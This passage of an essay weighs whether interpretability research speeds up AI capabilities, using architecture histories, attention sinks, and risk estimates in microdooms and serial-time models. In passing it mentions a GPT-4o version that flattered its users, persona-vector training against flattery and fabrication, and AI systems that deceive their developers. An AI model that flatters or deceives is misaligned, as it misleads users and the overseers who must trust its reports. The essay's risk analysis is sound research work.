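Arora and colleagues also proved that a recurrent model can solve multi-query recall exactly only if its state grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A fixed-size state must therefore lose information when the text is long enough, whatever matrices the model uses. Hybrid models avoid the worst of this loss by keeping some full attention.

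### What large models kept

Lawrence Chan wrote in 2023 that no capability advance credited to interpretability had persisted with scaling. He was right about H3 and Hyena as complete designs, since newer ones overtook both within about a year, but some of the ideas and tools around them lasted longer.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention, and describes FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software for these models. Later models also kept H3's short memory for recent tokens. The H3 paper presents this memory as a special state space model, but Gu and Dao describe it as a standard local convolution, a component that mixes each token with its nearest neighbours. Neither the software nor the convolution came from studying a trained network.

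The recall test is the clearest legacy of the induction-head work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used multi-query associative recall to test the design of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model released in October 2025. Kimi Linear has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention, the same ratio as Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier. Moonshot's researchers describe their layer as a refinement of an earlier linear-attention method, so any influence from the induction-head work was indirect, through several other papers.

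Chan's claim therefore needs a small correction. Hybrids are still used in large models, and a test that originated in interpretability research helped some of their developers choose between designs. But there is no public evidence that the leading closed models use hybrids, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the details of their architectures.

Academic researchers still use the tests. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) analyses hybrids mathematically using recall and selective copying, the other task that motivated Mamba. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) builds on the Zoology group's work. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mamba can continue repeated patterns but needs longer contexts than a transformer to do so.

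Other researchers would probably have come up with the same tests before long. Zoology traces associative recall to work on memory from 1969 and 1982, and to neural-network papers from 2014 and 2016. Fu and colleagues took their version from the 2016 paper. Anyone who wanted to know why state space models lagged behind attention could have tried it. The Anthropic paper gave researchers reason to think this old test mattered for language, which may have saved the field some months. It is unlikely to have saved several years, since many groups were already looking for alternatives to attention that need less compute.

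A rough calculation can estimate the largest plausible effect. Suppose hybrids have cut the training computation that every frontier model needs by a fifth, which nobody has shown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for pretraining to a third each year. At that rate, the saving from hybrids equals about 74 days of algorithmic progress, or 5 per cent of the progress over four years. If the induction-head finding deserves a tenth of the credit, it would have contributed 0.5 per cent. With an input share of 1 per cent, this single finding would give interpretability a relative yield, *k*, of about 0.5.

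If interpretability got all the credit, *k* would be about 5. Both figures would be higher using interpretability's smaller input share in 2022, and lower after allowing for a short lead time. Even a tenth of the credit seems generous, because H3 added little once attention was present and much of the later work was engineering.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

Two other discoveries are more likely to have influenced widely used models. Both concern what a transformer does when it has nothing useful to attend to.

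The weights that an attention head assigns to earlier tokens must add up to 100 per cent, even if none of those tokens is relevant. When none is, language models tend to put the weight on the first token, however uninformative it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In September 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues used attention sinks to explain why models broke down when developers discarded the oldest text to save memory. Discarding that text also removed the sink. When the first few tokens were kept along with the most recent ones, the models could keep generating fluent text for millions of tokens, although they no longer had access to the discarded text.

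In the same week, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria described a related behavior in vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Large models were reusing a few patches of dull background to store information about the whole image, which spoiled their maps of where objects were. Darcet and colleagues added blank tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead. The maps became cleaner, and the models got much better at locating objects without labels, while image classification accuracy changed little. Meta used registers again in DINOv3, its large vision model of 2025.

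Language model developers have also changed their designs to deal with attention sinks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each head a learned value that lets it attend to nothing. Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 ways of adding a gate that lets an attention head reduce its own output. They found that placing the gate just after the attention step improved performance and almost removed the sinks, and Qwen3-Next uses this design.

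Gated attention is the best example here of a gain that persisted with scaling, since the Qwen researchers tested it on models with up to 15 billion parameters and then built it into a larger one. But they found the best gate mostly by trying variants and measuring the results. Their analysis of attention sinks helped explain why the gate worked, though they would probably have adopted it for its performance even without the explanation.

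Lead times also look short. Two groups studying different kinds of model published within days of each other, and two months earlier a programmer, Evan Miller, had proposed in a blog post that attention heads be allowed to attend to nothing. Anyone who plotted a model's attention weights could see that the first token received an unusually large share.

The people who made these discoveries mainly wanted models to work better. Their work fits a broad definition of interpretability because they examined the insides of networks, but it doesn't count towards the specialists' *k*.

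### What researchers credit to interpretability

Christopher Potts prefers a broad definition of interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), he disputes the complaint that the field is not leading to improvements. He says one could make a very long list of examples, and his include the H3 and Based architectures, register tokens, and a 2013 project in which Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method to trace a classifier's decisions. He adds that careful study of how transformers represent a token's position led to the methods that now allow very long contexts.

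The positional methods matter most for capabilities, since nearly every current language model needs one. But Potts grants that many of these analyses were informal and relied partly on intuition and trial and error, unlike the structured work the field is known for. If all analysis of networks counts as interpretability, then interpretability contributes to most advances, but it is also no longer a small field. Potts's definition is reasonable for his purpose, which is to defend the value of analysis, but it doesn't support the claim that a few hundred specialists have an outsized effect.

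His examples also give little evidence of how large the contributions were. He lists H3 and Based but leaves out later measurements in which H3 was well behind Mamba and Based well behind a transformer at recall. He also lists only successes, but an estimate of *k* has to include failed projects too.

An earlier study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), tried to measure the field's influence more systematically. Marius Mosbach and colleagues examined research on language processing from 2018 to 2023. They built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers from two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and the papers that cited or were cited by those. They also surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers to classify how each had used work on interpretability and analysis.

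Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers often cited interpretability work and that it was central in the citation network. Most people they surveyed thought the work was important for progress and said they used its findings or concepts in their own research. Mosbach and colleagues also found many new methods that depended on interpretability findings. But the most influential papers from outside the field generally cited interpretability work without being driven by it.

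The last result fits the history of H3 and its successors, where an interpretability finding was one motivation but most of the gain came from elsewhere. It also matters most for the field-size argument, because a few very influential papers may account for much of the progress. The study covers a period when most interpretability research was on smaller language models, and its definition of interpretability includes a lot of analysis that doesn't involve a network's internals. Citations and opinions can show that people read the work and found it useful, but not how much sooner a capability arrived because of it.

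### A small field or an immature one

On the evidence so far, interpretability specialists have contributed only a little, and indirectly, to capabilities. This may be because the field is small, in which case its contribution should grow roughly in line with its share of effort. Or it may be because the field's tools are not yet good, in which case each researcher could contribute much more once the tools improve.

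With the figures used in "From a share of effort to days of acceleration", a field with 1 per cent of the effort and a *k* of 0.3 makes the capabilities expected in five years arrive about 3 days sooner. If its share of effort doubles, they arrive about 5 or 6 days sooner. If its share stays the same and *k* rises to 3, they arrive about 27 days sooner. A count of today's researchers can reveal a rise in the field's share of effort but not a rise in *k*.

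Bushnaq, Nanda, Hobbhahn and Chan all expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares also warns about what could happen if the field succeeds. He still supports the research despite this risk, and guesses that it is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities.

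The safety record helps distinguish the two explanations. Interpretability accounts for only about 1 per cent of all AI research effort, but a fifth or more of technical safety research. If its small share were the whole explanation, the field should have contributed little to capabilities but a respectable amount to safety, which most of its researchers are trying to improve. Yet Potts writes that he has no safety success story to point to. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users in spring 2025. OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour, without using its internals as far as the public knows.

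Interpretability has had few practical results in either safety or capabilities, which suggests that its tools were immature, at least until August 2025. This isn't conclusive, because a couple of hundred people may be too few to produce practical safety tools, whatever their share of the field. But it weakens the claim that interpretability has contributed little to capabilities only because capabilities research is so much larger.

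Companies that sell interpretability tools expect them to improve quickly. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho uses the same GPT-4o episode to argue for better debugging tools. OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that something felt off, and Ho thinks such tools might have let them find the cause. He also expects interpretability to give developers more control over training, let them edit particular mechanisms and make it cheaper to copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one. These are a vendor's hopes, and the piece reports no measured gains in training. If they come true, most of them would help capabilities as much as safety.

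Ho's guess that fewer than 150 people worked full-time on interpretability supports both explanations. He uses it to argue that researchers have barely begun to explore the subject, so more investment would bring large returns. If he is right about the returns, today's small field is a poor guide to what a larger one could do.

Interpretability can be used during training, as a 2025 paper shows. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found directions in a model's internal activity, which they call persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They then trained models on data that encouraged a trait while pushing the activity in the same direction. Because the push already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the model. When the researchers removed the push, the trait was weaker than after ordinary training, and scores on a general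 knowledge test had fallen little.

The result is useful for safety and also for a company training a chatbot on imperfect data. It therefore supports the expectation that the two benefits rise together, though only on a small scale. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method kept them from getting worse instead of adding a new ability. This gain is much smaller than the tenfold saving in computation that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined from a breakthrough on superposition.

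Some people expect AI companies to push harder for capability gains as interpretability tools improve. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post from October 2024, compares the field to the space race, in which Moon rockets shared much of their technology with nuclear missiles. The author thinks that companies will use interpretability to find inefficiencies inside their models, and that this partly explains the field's popularity. The post's evidence is a hopeful sentence from the Hyena paper, which it credits with breaking the attention bottleneck. Zoology had already shown that Hyena lagged behind a good transformer, so the example is weak, but the commercial incentive doesn't depend on it.

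A commenter under Soares's post suggested another reason *k* might rise. As models become larger, trial and error costs more, so researchers may look for ideas in places they used to ignore. The commenter asked whether this describes modern research correctly. If it does, interpretability would become more valuable relative to trial and error even if its tools didn't improve. AI agents that run cheap experiments continuously could have the opposite effect.

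Potts recommends that interpretability researchers "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and diversify away from safety, which would raise *k*. Anthropic's team has since moved in the other direction, towards work that can be used sooner for safety. One of the main reasons to expect a low *k* is that specialists are not trying to improve capabilities, and if they follow Potts's advice, that will no longer be true of many of them.

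So far, the evidence for a rising *k* is weak. Hybrids and gated attention are now used in large models, but specialists contributed only a test to hybrids and probably very little to gated attention, where the Qwen team did its own analysis. If capabilities teams keep doing their own analysis, interpretability tools could become important to AI progress while the specialists' share of the credit stays small. Specialists would still have some influence over how fast that happens, because capabilities teams can use the methods they publish.

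## Whether a small contribution can be neglected

Premise 3 is that interpretability's contribution to capabilities is too small to matter beside its safety benefit. One defence is the relative version of the argument, which measures each contribution against the field that receives it. Suppose interpretability has built up 100 units of understanding and capabilities research 10,000, and a new finding adds ten units to both. Interpretability grows by 10 per cent and capabilities research by 0.1 per cent, so interpretability's total rises from 1 per cent of capabilities research's total to about 1.1 per cent.

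Almost any finding would pass this test. The ratio rises as long as capabilities research gains less than 100 times as much as interpretability does, so a finding worth 10 units to interpretability and 900 to capabilities research would still count as an improvement.

The test is based on the idea of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that increase safety. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The choice of how to measure progress matters, and the idea does not require measuring it as a percentage of what a field already knows.

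### Percentages and deadlines

Safety researchers need to finish certain work before somebody builds a dangerous system. Their chance of finishing in time can fall even if the ratio of safety to capabilities research improves.

Suppose that interpretability research adds 30 units of progress a year and capabilities research adds 1,000. A finding worth ten units to interpretability saves its researchers four months. If the same finding is worth 500 units to capabilities research, dangerous systems arrive six months sooner. Safety researchers then have a net two months less, even though the ratio of total interpretability progress to total capabilities progress has risen from 1 to 1.05 per cent.

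It is better to compare the time a finding saves safety researchers with the time it takes away from them. The ratio is sure to give the same answer as this comparison only if both fields grow by the same percentage each year. Here interpretability grows by 30 per cent and capabilities research by 10, so the ratio is too lenient. If the growth rates were swapped, it would be too strict.

The relative version does hold in its original form, where both fields gain ten units. Interpretability then saves four months, and capabilities research saves less than four days.

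### Work that extra people cannot shorten

Nate Soares thinks that some time matters far more than other time. In *A note about differential technological development*, he objects to researchers who defend their work on the grounds that it advances alignment more than capabilities. His simplified model supposes that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side. It would take 180 people five years to do them all, or, more realistically, 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
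- The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. Nobody can finish any of these four in less than 25 years, however many people help.

If powerful AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the parts of alignment that take 25 years with one year to spare. Work that brings powerful AI forward by two years leaves them only 24 years, so they can't finish those parts in time. This holds even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of the other research, which would make alignment 90 per cent finished when measured in person-years.

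In this model, smaller accelerations are harmless unless they use up the remaining margin. An input share of 1 per cent and a relative yield, *k*, of one gave an acceleration of about nine days over five years. Losing nine days would be fatal if there were only five to spare, but would make no difference if there were a year. Nobody knows the real margin, so a small acceleration adds a small probability of disaster. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from ten years too short to ten years too long, losing nine days has about a 0.12 per cent chance of causing disaster.

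Another implication of the model weakens Soares's case. If powerful AI is only six years away, nobody will finish the 25-year pieces, with or without another nine days. Losing nine days matters only if there is some chance of having enough time to finish them.

How strongly the model counts against interpretability depends on what kind of work interpretability is. Soares's clearest example of work that can be divided among many people is a large group using transparency tools to study how an artificial mind thinks. His clearest example of slow work is developing a theoretical understanding of minds, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. By that division, much of interpretability cannot shorten the 25-year pieces. A commenter under his note replied that parts of interpretability are serial too, such as finding the best way to interpret transformers. If a finding took a year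 off all four pieces, researchers could lose nine days in exchange without being worse off. Taking a year off only one piece would gain nothing, because the other three would still take 25 years each.

Another commenter asked whether Soares had a similar model for building powerful AI without aligning it. If capabilities research also has slow steps that extra people cannot shorten, help with the other steps would not make powerful AI arrive sooner. The commenter guessed that Soares expects few such steps, because developers may only need to continue with something like current methods.

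The assumption that alignment needs decades of serial thought is the hardest to check. One reader pointed out that engineering work divides well among many people, as rapid wartime technological progress shows. Someone in the thread replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody works out how to do it even in principle.

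Another reply is that researchers might reach "alignment escape velocity". They might lack a complete theory but know how to align present systems well enough to use them to align the next ones, and so stay ahead of each increase in capability. Such systems might also do the slow work. The hypothetical digital copies in Forethought's survey think 30 times as fast as a person, so they could do 25 years of thinking in ten months. But people would have to trust those systems before the theory existed, which is risky if they need the theory to judge whether a system can be trusted.

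Soares's model is a useful warning against adding up different kinds of progress. It is little help in deciding how much nine days matter, because that depends almost entirely on the deadline and the length of the slow work, and Soares chose both numbers for illustration.

### When the larger field gets more from a finding

A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the H3 design, argued that the size of capabilities research is instead a reason to worry about publication. People can use an interpretability advance for either alignment or capabilities, and the commenter expected most of the use to go to capabilities because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it.

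The larger field's advantage is greatest for findings whose uses are hard to see, which are also the ones an author is least able to judge before publishing. As an invented example, if each researcher who reads a finding has one chance in 10,000 of noticing a use for it in their own field, the chance that at least one notices a use is 1 per cent among 100 interpretability researchers and 63 per cent among 10,000 capabilities researchers. If the use is more obvious and each reader has one chance in 100, the figures are 63 per cent and almost 100 per cent. If capability problems are easier, as the commenter believed, each capabilities researcher is also more likely to notice a use than each interpretability researcher.

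Another commenter replied that the conclusion does not clearly follow. A problem may be easy because it has many solutions, and someone who already has several may gain nothing from one more. But someone with no way to solve a hard problem could gain a great deal from a single workable approach. This commenter was making a point about logic, not about the real-world data, and allowed that alignment may be so hard that most interpretability does not help with it at all.

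The reply is right when solutions replace one another. A developer with five ways of handling long texts will use the best one, so a sixth helps only if it is better than the other five. The reply is wrong when gains accumulate. A developer who has already made a hundred efficiency improvements will still want a finding that cuts the remaining computation by 5 per cent.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fall between these cases, because the savings from different changes to a small transformer partly overlapped. Measured in logarithms, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains. So one more method usually still improves training efficiency, and the reversed argument is stronger in this area.

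The reply also depends on interpretability producing workable approaches to alignment. The commenter who made the reversed argument knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, called activation additions, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others in the thread mentioned a similar method that a different group had developed around the same time. These are few examples, but they date from 2023, when there were also few examples of interpretability improving capabilities.

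The two commenters differed less in their recommendations than in their arguments. The first wanted researchers to focus on subjects such as the values models acquire, where any use of the results is likely to be for alignment. This commenter therefore expected solving superposition to do more harm than good, especially if powerful AI is far away and capabilities researchers have time to build on the solution. The second granted that targeted projects may solve their chosen problems faster and with fewer resources, but thought ambitious projects were more likely to help with problems nobody had known to look for.

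The post concludes that publishing interpretability research is "both pretty risky, and extremely valuable", and leaves open whether it is worth the risk. It suggests learning from military research, in which many people share results without making them public. The rules could be looser, since no adversary is trying hard to get the findings. Sharing results this way would reduce the number of readers who work on capabilities, which the reversed argument depends on, but it would also cut off independent researchers whom nobody in the trusted group knows.

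### One researcher or a rule for everyone

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10 per cent. The commenter estimated that such a change might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The commenter's opponent had maintained that almost no individual has a substantial effect, but agreed that norms could. However, the opponent expected norms to affect interpretability as well as capabilities, and thought the ones Hobbhahn and Chan suggested would increase the risk on balance.

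The 10 per cent guess is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. A norm about interpretability cannot hold back more capability progress than interpretability causes. If interpretability receives 1 per cent of the effort, *k* is one and returns to effort (λ) are 0.5, the whole field speeds up progress by only about 0.5 per cent. Speeding it up by 10 per cent would require a *k* of about 21. The guess can therefore be right only if the field is extraordinarily productive or the norm spreads well beyond interpretability. A rule that limited only publication would slow progress even less, because a company could still use what its own team finds.

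A strict norm might even speed up capabilities. One commenter, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, has colleagues who regularly publish papers that the safety community might call capabilities work. They will publish something anyway. If they moved to interpretability, they would probably prefer topics useful for both safety and capabilities, which the commenter still considered an improvement. The acceleration formula supports this as long as *k* is below one.

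There is also some dispute about whether one researcher's effect is as small as it looks. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* starts with a rough count of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, then asks how many do work similar enough to a given project to make its contribution negligible. Its example is robustness, the ability of a system to cope with unusual inputs. About 50 papers on robustness in deep learning appeared at ICML 2022, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that sub-field. Most of the 50 concerned present-day applications and had little to do with very powerful AI. The post's "guesstimate" is that about ten are relevant to the comparison.

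In a group of ten, each person's share of the work is large, but the group covers only a small part of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI depends equally on 100 sub-fields, each with about ten relevant people. Someone who does a tenth of the work in one sub-field then contributes 0.1 per cent of the total. That is far more than one part in 300,000, and over five years it would bring powerful AI forward by nearly two days if λ were one. According to the same post, alignment research that makes existing products 5 per cent better is less worrying than research that unlocks new capabilities. In the example, unlocking new capabilities would mean opening up a sub-field that all the others need.

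### Converting acceleration into risk

The commenter guesses that a 10 per cent change in speed would change extinction risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. If the effect is proportional, a 0.1 per cent change in speed would change the risk by 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points, or between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

A successful safety technique could easily outweigh the harm from a slight acceleration of capabilities. If a new method of detecting deception lowered the risk of extinction from 20 to 19.9 per cent, the benefit would be at least ten times the harm from a 0.1 per cent acceleration. But most researchers do not produce such a technique, and the estimated benefit of one person's work is about as large as the harm.

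*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a career's benefit in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that expanding the field to 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. Under these assumptions, one additional career averts 49 microdooms. A 0.1 per cent acceleration causes between 10 and 100, so by these figures someone who brings powerful AI forward by two days could cancel the benefit of a safety career.

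The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and they assume that AI poses more than a 20 per cent existential risk. Still, the comparison shows why an effect should not be dismissed just because it is a fraction of a per cent, since the benefit of one safety career is also a fraction of a per cent.

If nobody knows how much spare time there is, scaling in proportion is reasonable because each additional day has about the same chance of being the one that matters. The size of the original guess is much less well supported, so it helps to compare it with estimates from other ways of valuing time.

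A commenter on Soares's note thought the key period runs from understanding the basic shape of what will lead to human-level AI to the arrival of strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period is worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. If the period is five years, an extra six months is about a seventh of a doubling. The next table compares this guess with the one about publication norms and with the serial-time model, using the 20-year range of possible margins for the model.

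| Basis for the estimate | Cost of losing 9 days | Cost of losing 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about publication norms | 0.005–0.05 points | 0.1–1 point |
| Guess about doubling the key period | 0.004–0.007 points | 0.07–0.14 points |
| Serial-time model with an unknown margin | 0.12 points | 2.5 points |

The second row measures the value of the future and the other rows measure the probability of disaster, but the units are close enough for a rough comparison. The serial-time figures are the highest because they assume that missing the deadline always means disaster. They would halve if the margin could lie anywhere in a 40-year range. The two guesses roughly agree at their lower ends. This is mildly reassuring, though both come from people in the same small community and may share mistakes.

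Measuring only speed may also miss more important effects. The commenter who proposed the doubling rule thought that research often had a much smaller effect on timelines than on other things, such as the attitudes of the people developing AI. If interpretability results persuaded developers to take a danger seriously, that could matter more than a nine-day change in timelines.

### Discounting harm and benefit alike

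Anyone who ignores a researcher's harm because it is too small to count must ignore the same researcher's benefit for the same reason. This symmetry condition does not require the harm and the benefit to be equal, only that smallness not be used to dismiss just one of them. A researcher cannot consistently say that one more person makes no difference to capabilities but is badly needed in safety, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

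Converting speed to risk allows a direct comparison. The following table is based on the guess about publication norms, with the whole field's effect divided among 200 interpretability specialists.

| Relative yield *k* | Increase in the speed of progress | Microdooms caused by the field | Microdooms per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 5–50 | 0.025–0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50–500 | 0.25–2.5 |
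| 10 | 5% | 500–5,000 | 2.5–25 |

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* provides other estimates of the benefit, besides the figure of 49 microdooms for an additional career. Its middle estimate gives 2,500 safety researchers a 50 per cent chance of reducing extinction risk by 5 percentage points over five years, which works out at 10 microdooms each. Its low estimate gives 10,000 researchers a 1 per cent chance of a 1-point reduction, or 0.01 microdooms each.

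If *k* is one or less, the two higher estimates of the benefit are at least four times the harm. If *k* is ten, the harm could be more than twice the middle estimate. On the low estimate, where the field contributes almost nothing to safety, the harm exceeds the benefit at every *k* in the table, even 0.1. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much good the research does as well as on *k*.

All three benefit figures are for safety research in general, and interpretability may do better or worse. A commenter under *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argued that the hard part of safety research is making its effect positive. The commenter said that even useless research does harm by distracting people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

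Some differences between harm and benefit do justify treating them differently. Safety research is much smaller than capabilities research, so one person is a larger part of it. This is a good reason to expect an individual's benefit to exceed the harm, and it is the part of the relative version of the argument that still holds after percentages are converted into time.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. On the logarithmic curve in the microdoom model, the 350 people already working avert an average of about 290 microdooms each, six times as many as the next person to join would. Each new specialist does almost as much harm as the last, because each adds a tiny amount to a very large total. So the balance of benefit to harm is less favourable for a newcomer than for the average researcher, and it worsens as the safety field grows.

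People also appeal to replaceability, arguing that others would soon make the same finding anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this a dangerous argument, cites Christiano's defence of RLHF as an example, and maintains that the downsides are much larger than they may appear. The symmetry condition applies here too, because if others would soon make the finding, that limits the benefit to safety as much as the harm. Replaceability favours publication only when others would soon have discovered the use for capabilities but not the use for safety. That might be true of a tool for detecting deception, which few companies would build for profit, but it is unlikely to be true of a general account of how transformers store information.

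### Six months sooner, with better tools

Some people defend open research whether or not its contribution to capabilities is small. In a comment on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, 1a3orn compared two futures five years away. In one, interpretability tools have advanced capabilities by six months, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools do not exist. 1a3orn preferred the future with the tools.

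Technologies such as cars, guns and programming libraries became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small changes. If interpretability is mainly a search for one large insight, a small group might find it in private without losing much. But if success means a standard software package that most developers use, secrecy would shut out the people needed to make it work.

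Six months is a large concession. It implies a *k* of about 21 on the same assumptions as before, so 1a3orn's position could hold even if premise 2 failed completely. The guess about publication norms implies that losing six months adds 0.1 to 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. If that risk would otherwise be 20 per cent, the tools would have to remove between a two-hundredth and a twentieth of it to compensate. They would have to remove an eighth if the serial-time figure of 2.5 points is right.

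A twentieth is a modest requirement for tools that really let developers see what their models are doing. An eighth is harder to meet, and tools that help engineers fix faults but miss deliberate deception would meet neither. 1a3orn describes developers looking inside their models to improve them, and many of those improvements would be commercial. Using a tool more makes it better, but not necessarily at the task that matters for safety.

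Soares accepted in his post that secrecy has real drawbacks and that open publication could in principle both hasten powerful AI and improve the odds of surviving it, but he suspected that in practice it does not. He proposed instead a network of researchers from different organisations who share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered it much more important for companies to keep direct capabilities research private.

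Soares mainly disagrees with 1a3orn about the order of events. 1a3orn imagines losing the six months and getting working tools together, whereas Soares expects the capability improvements to come first. If powerful AI arrived before the tools were ready, the world would have lost the six months and gained nothing in return.
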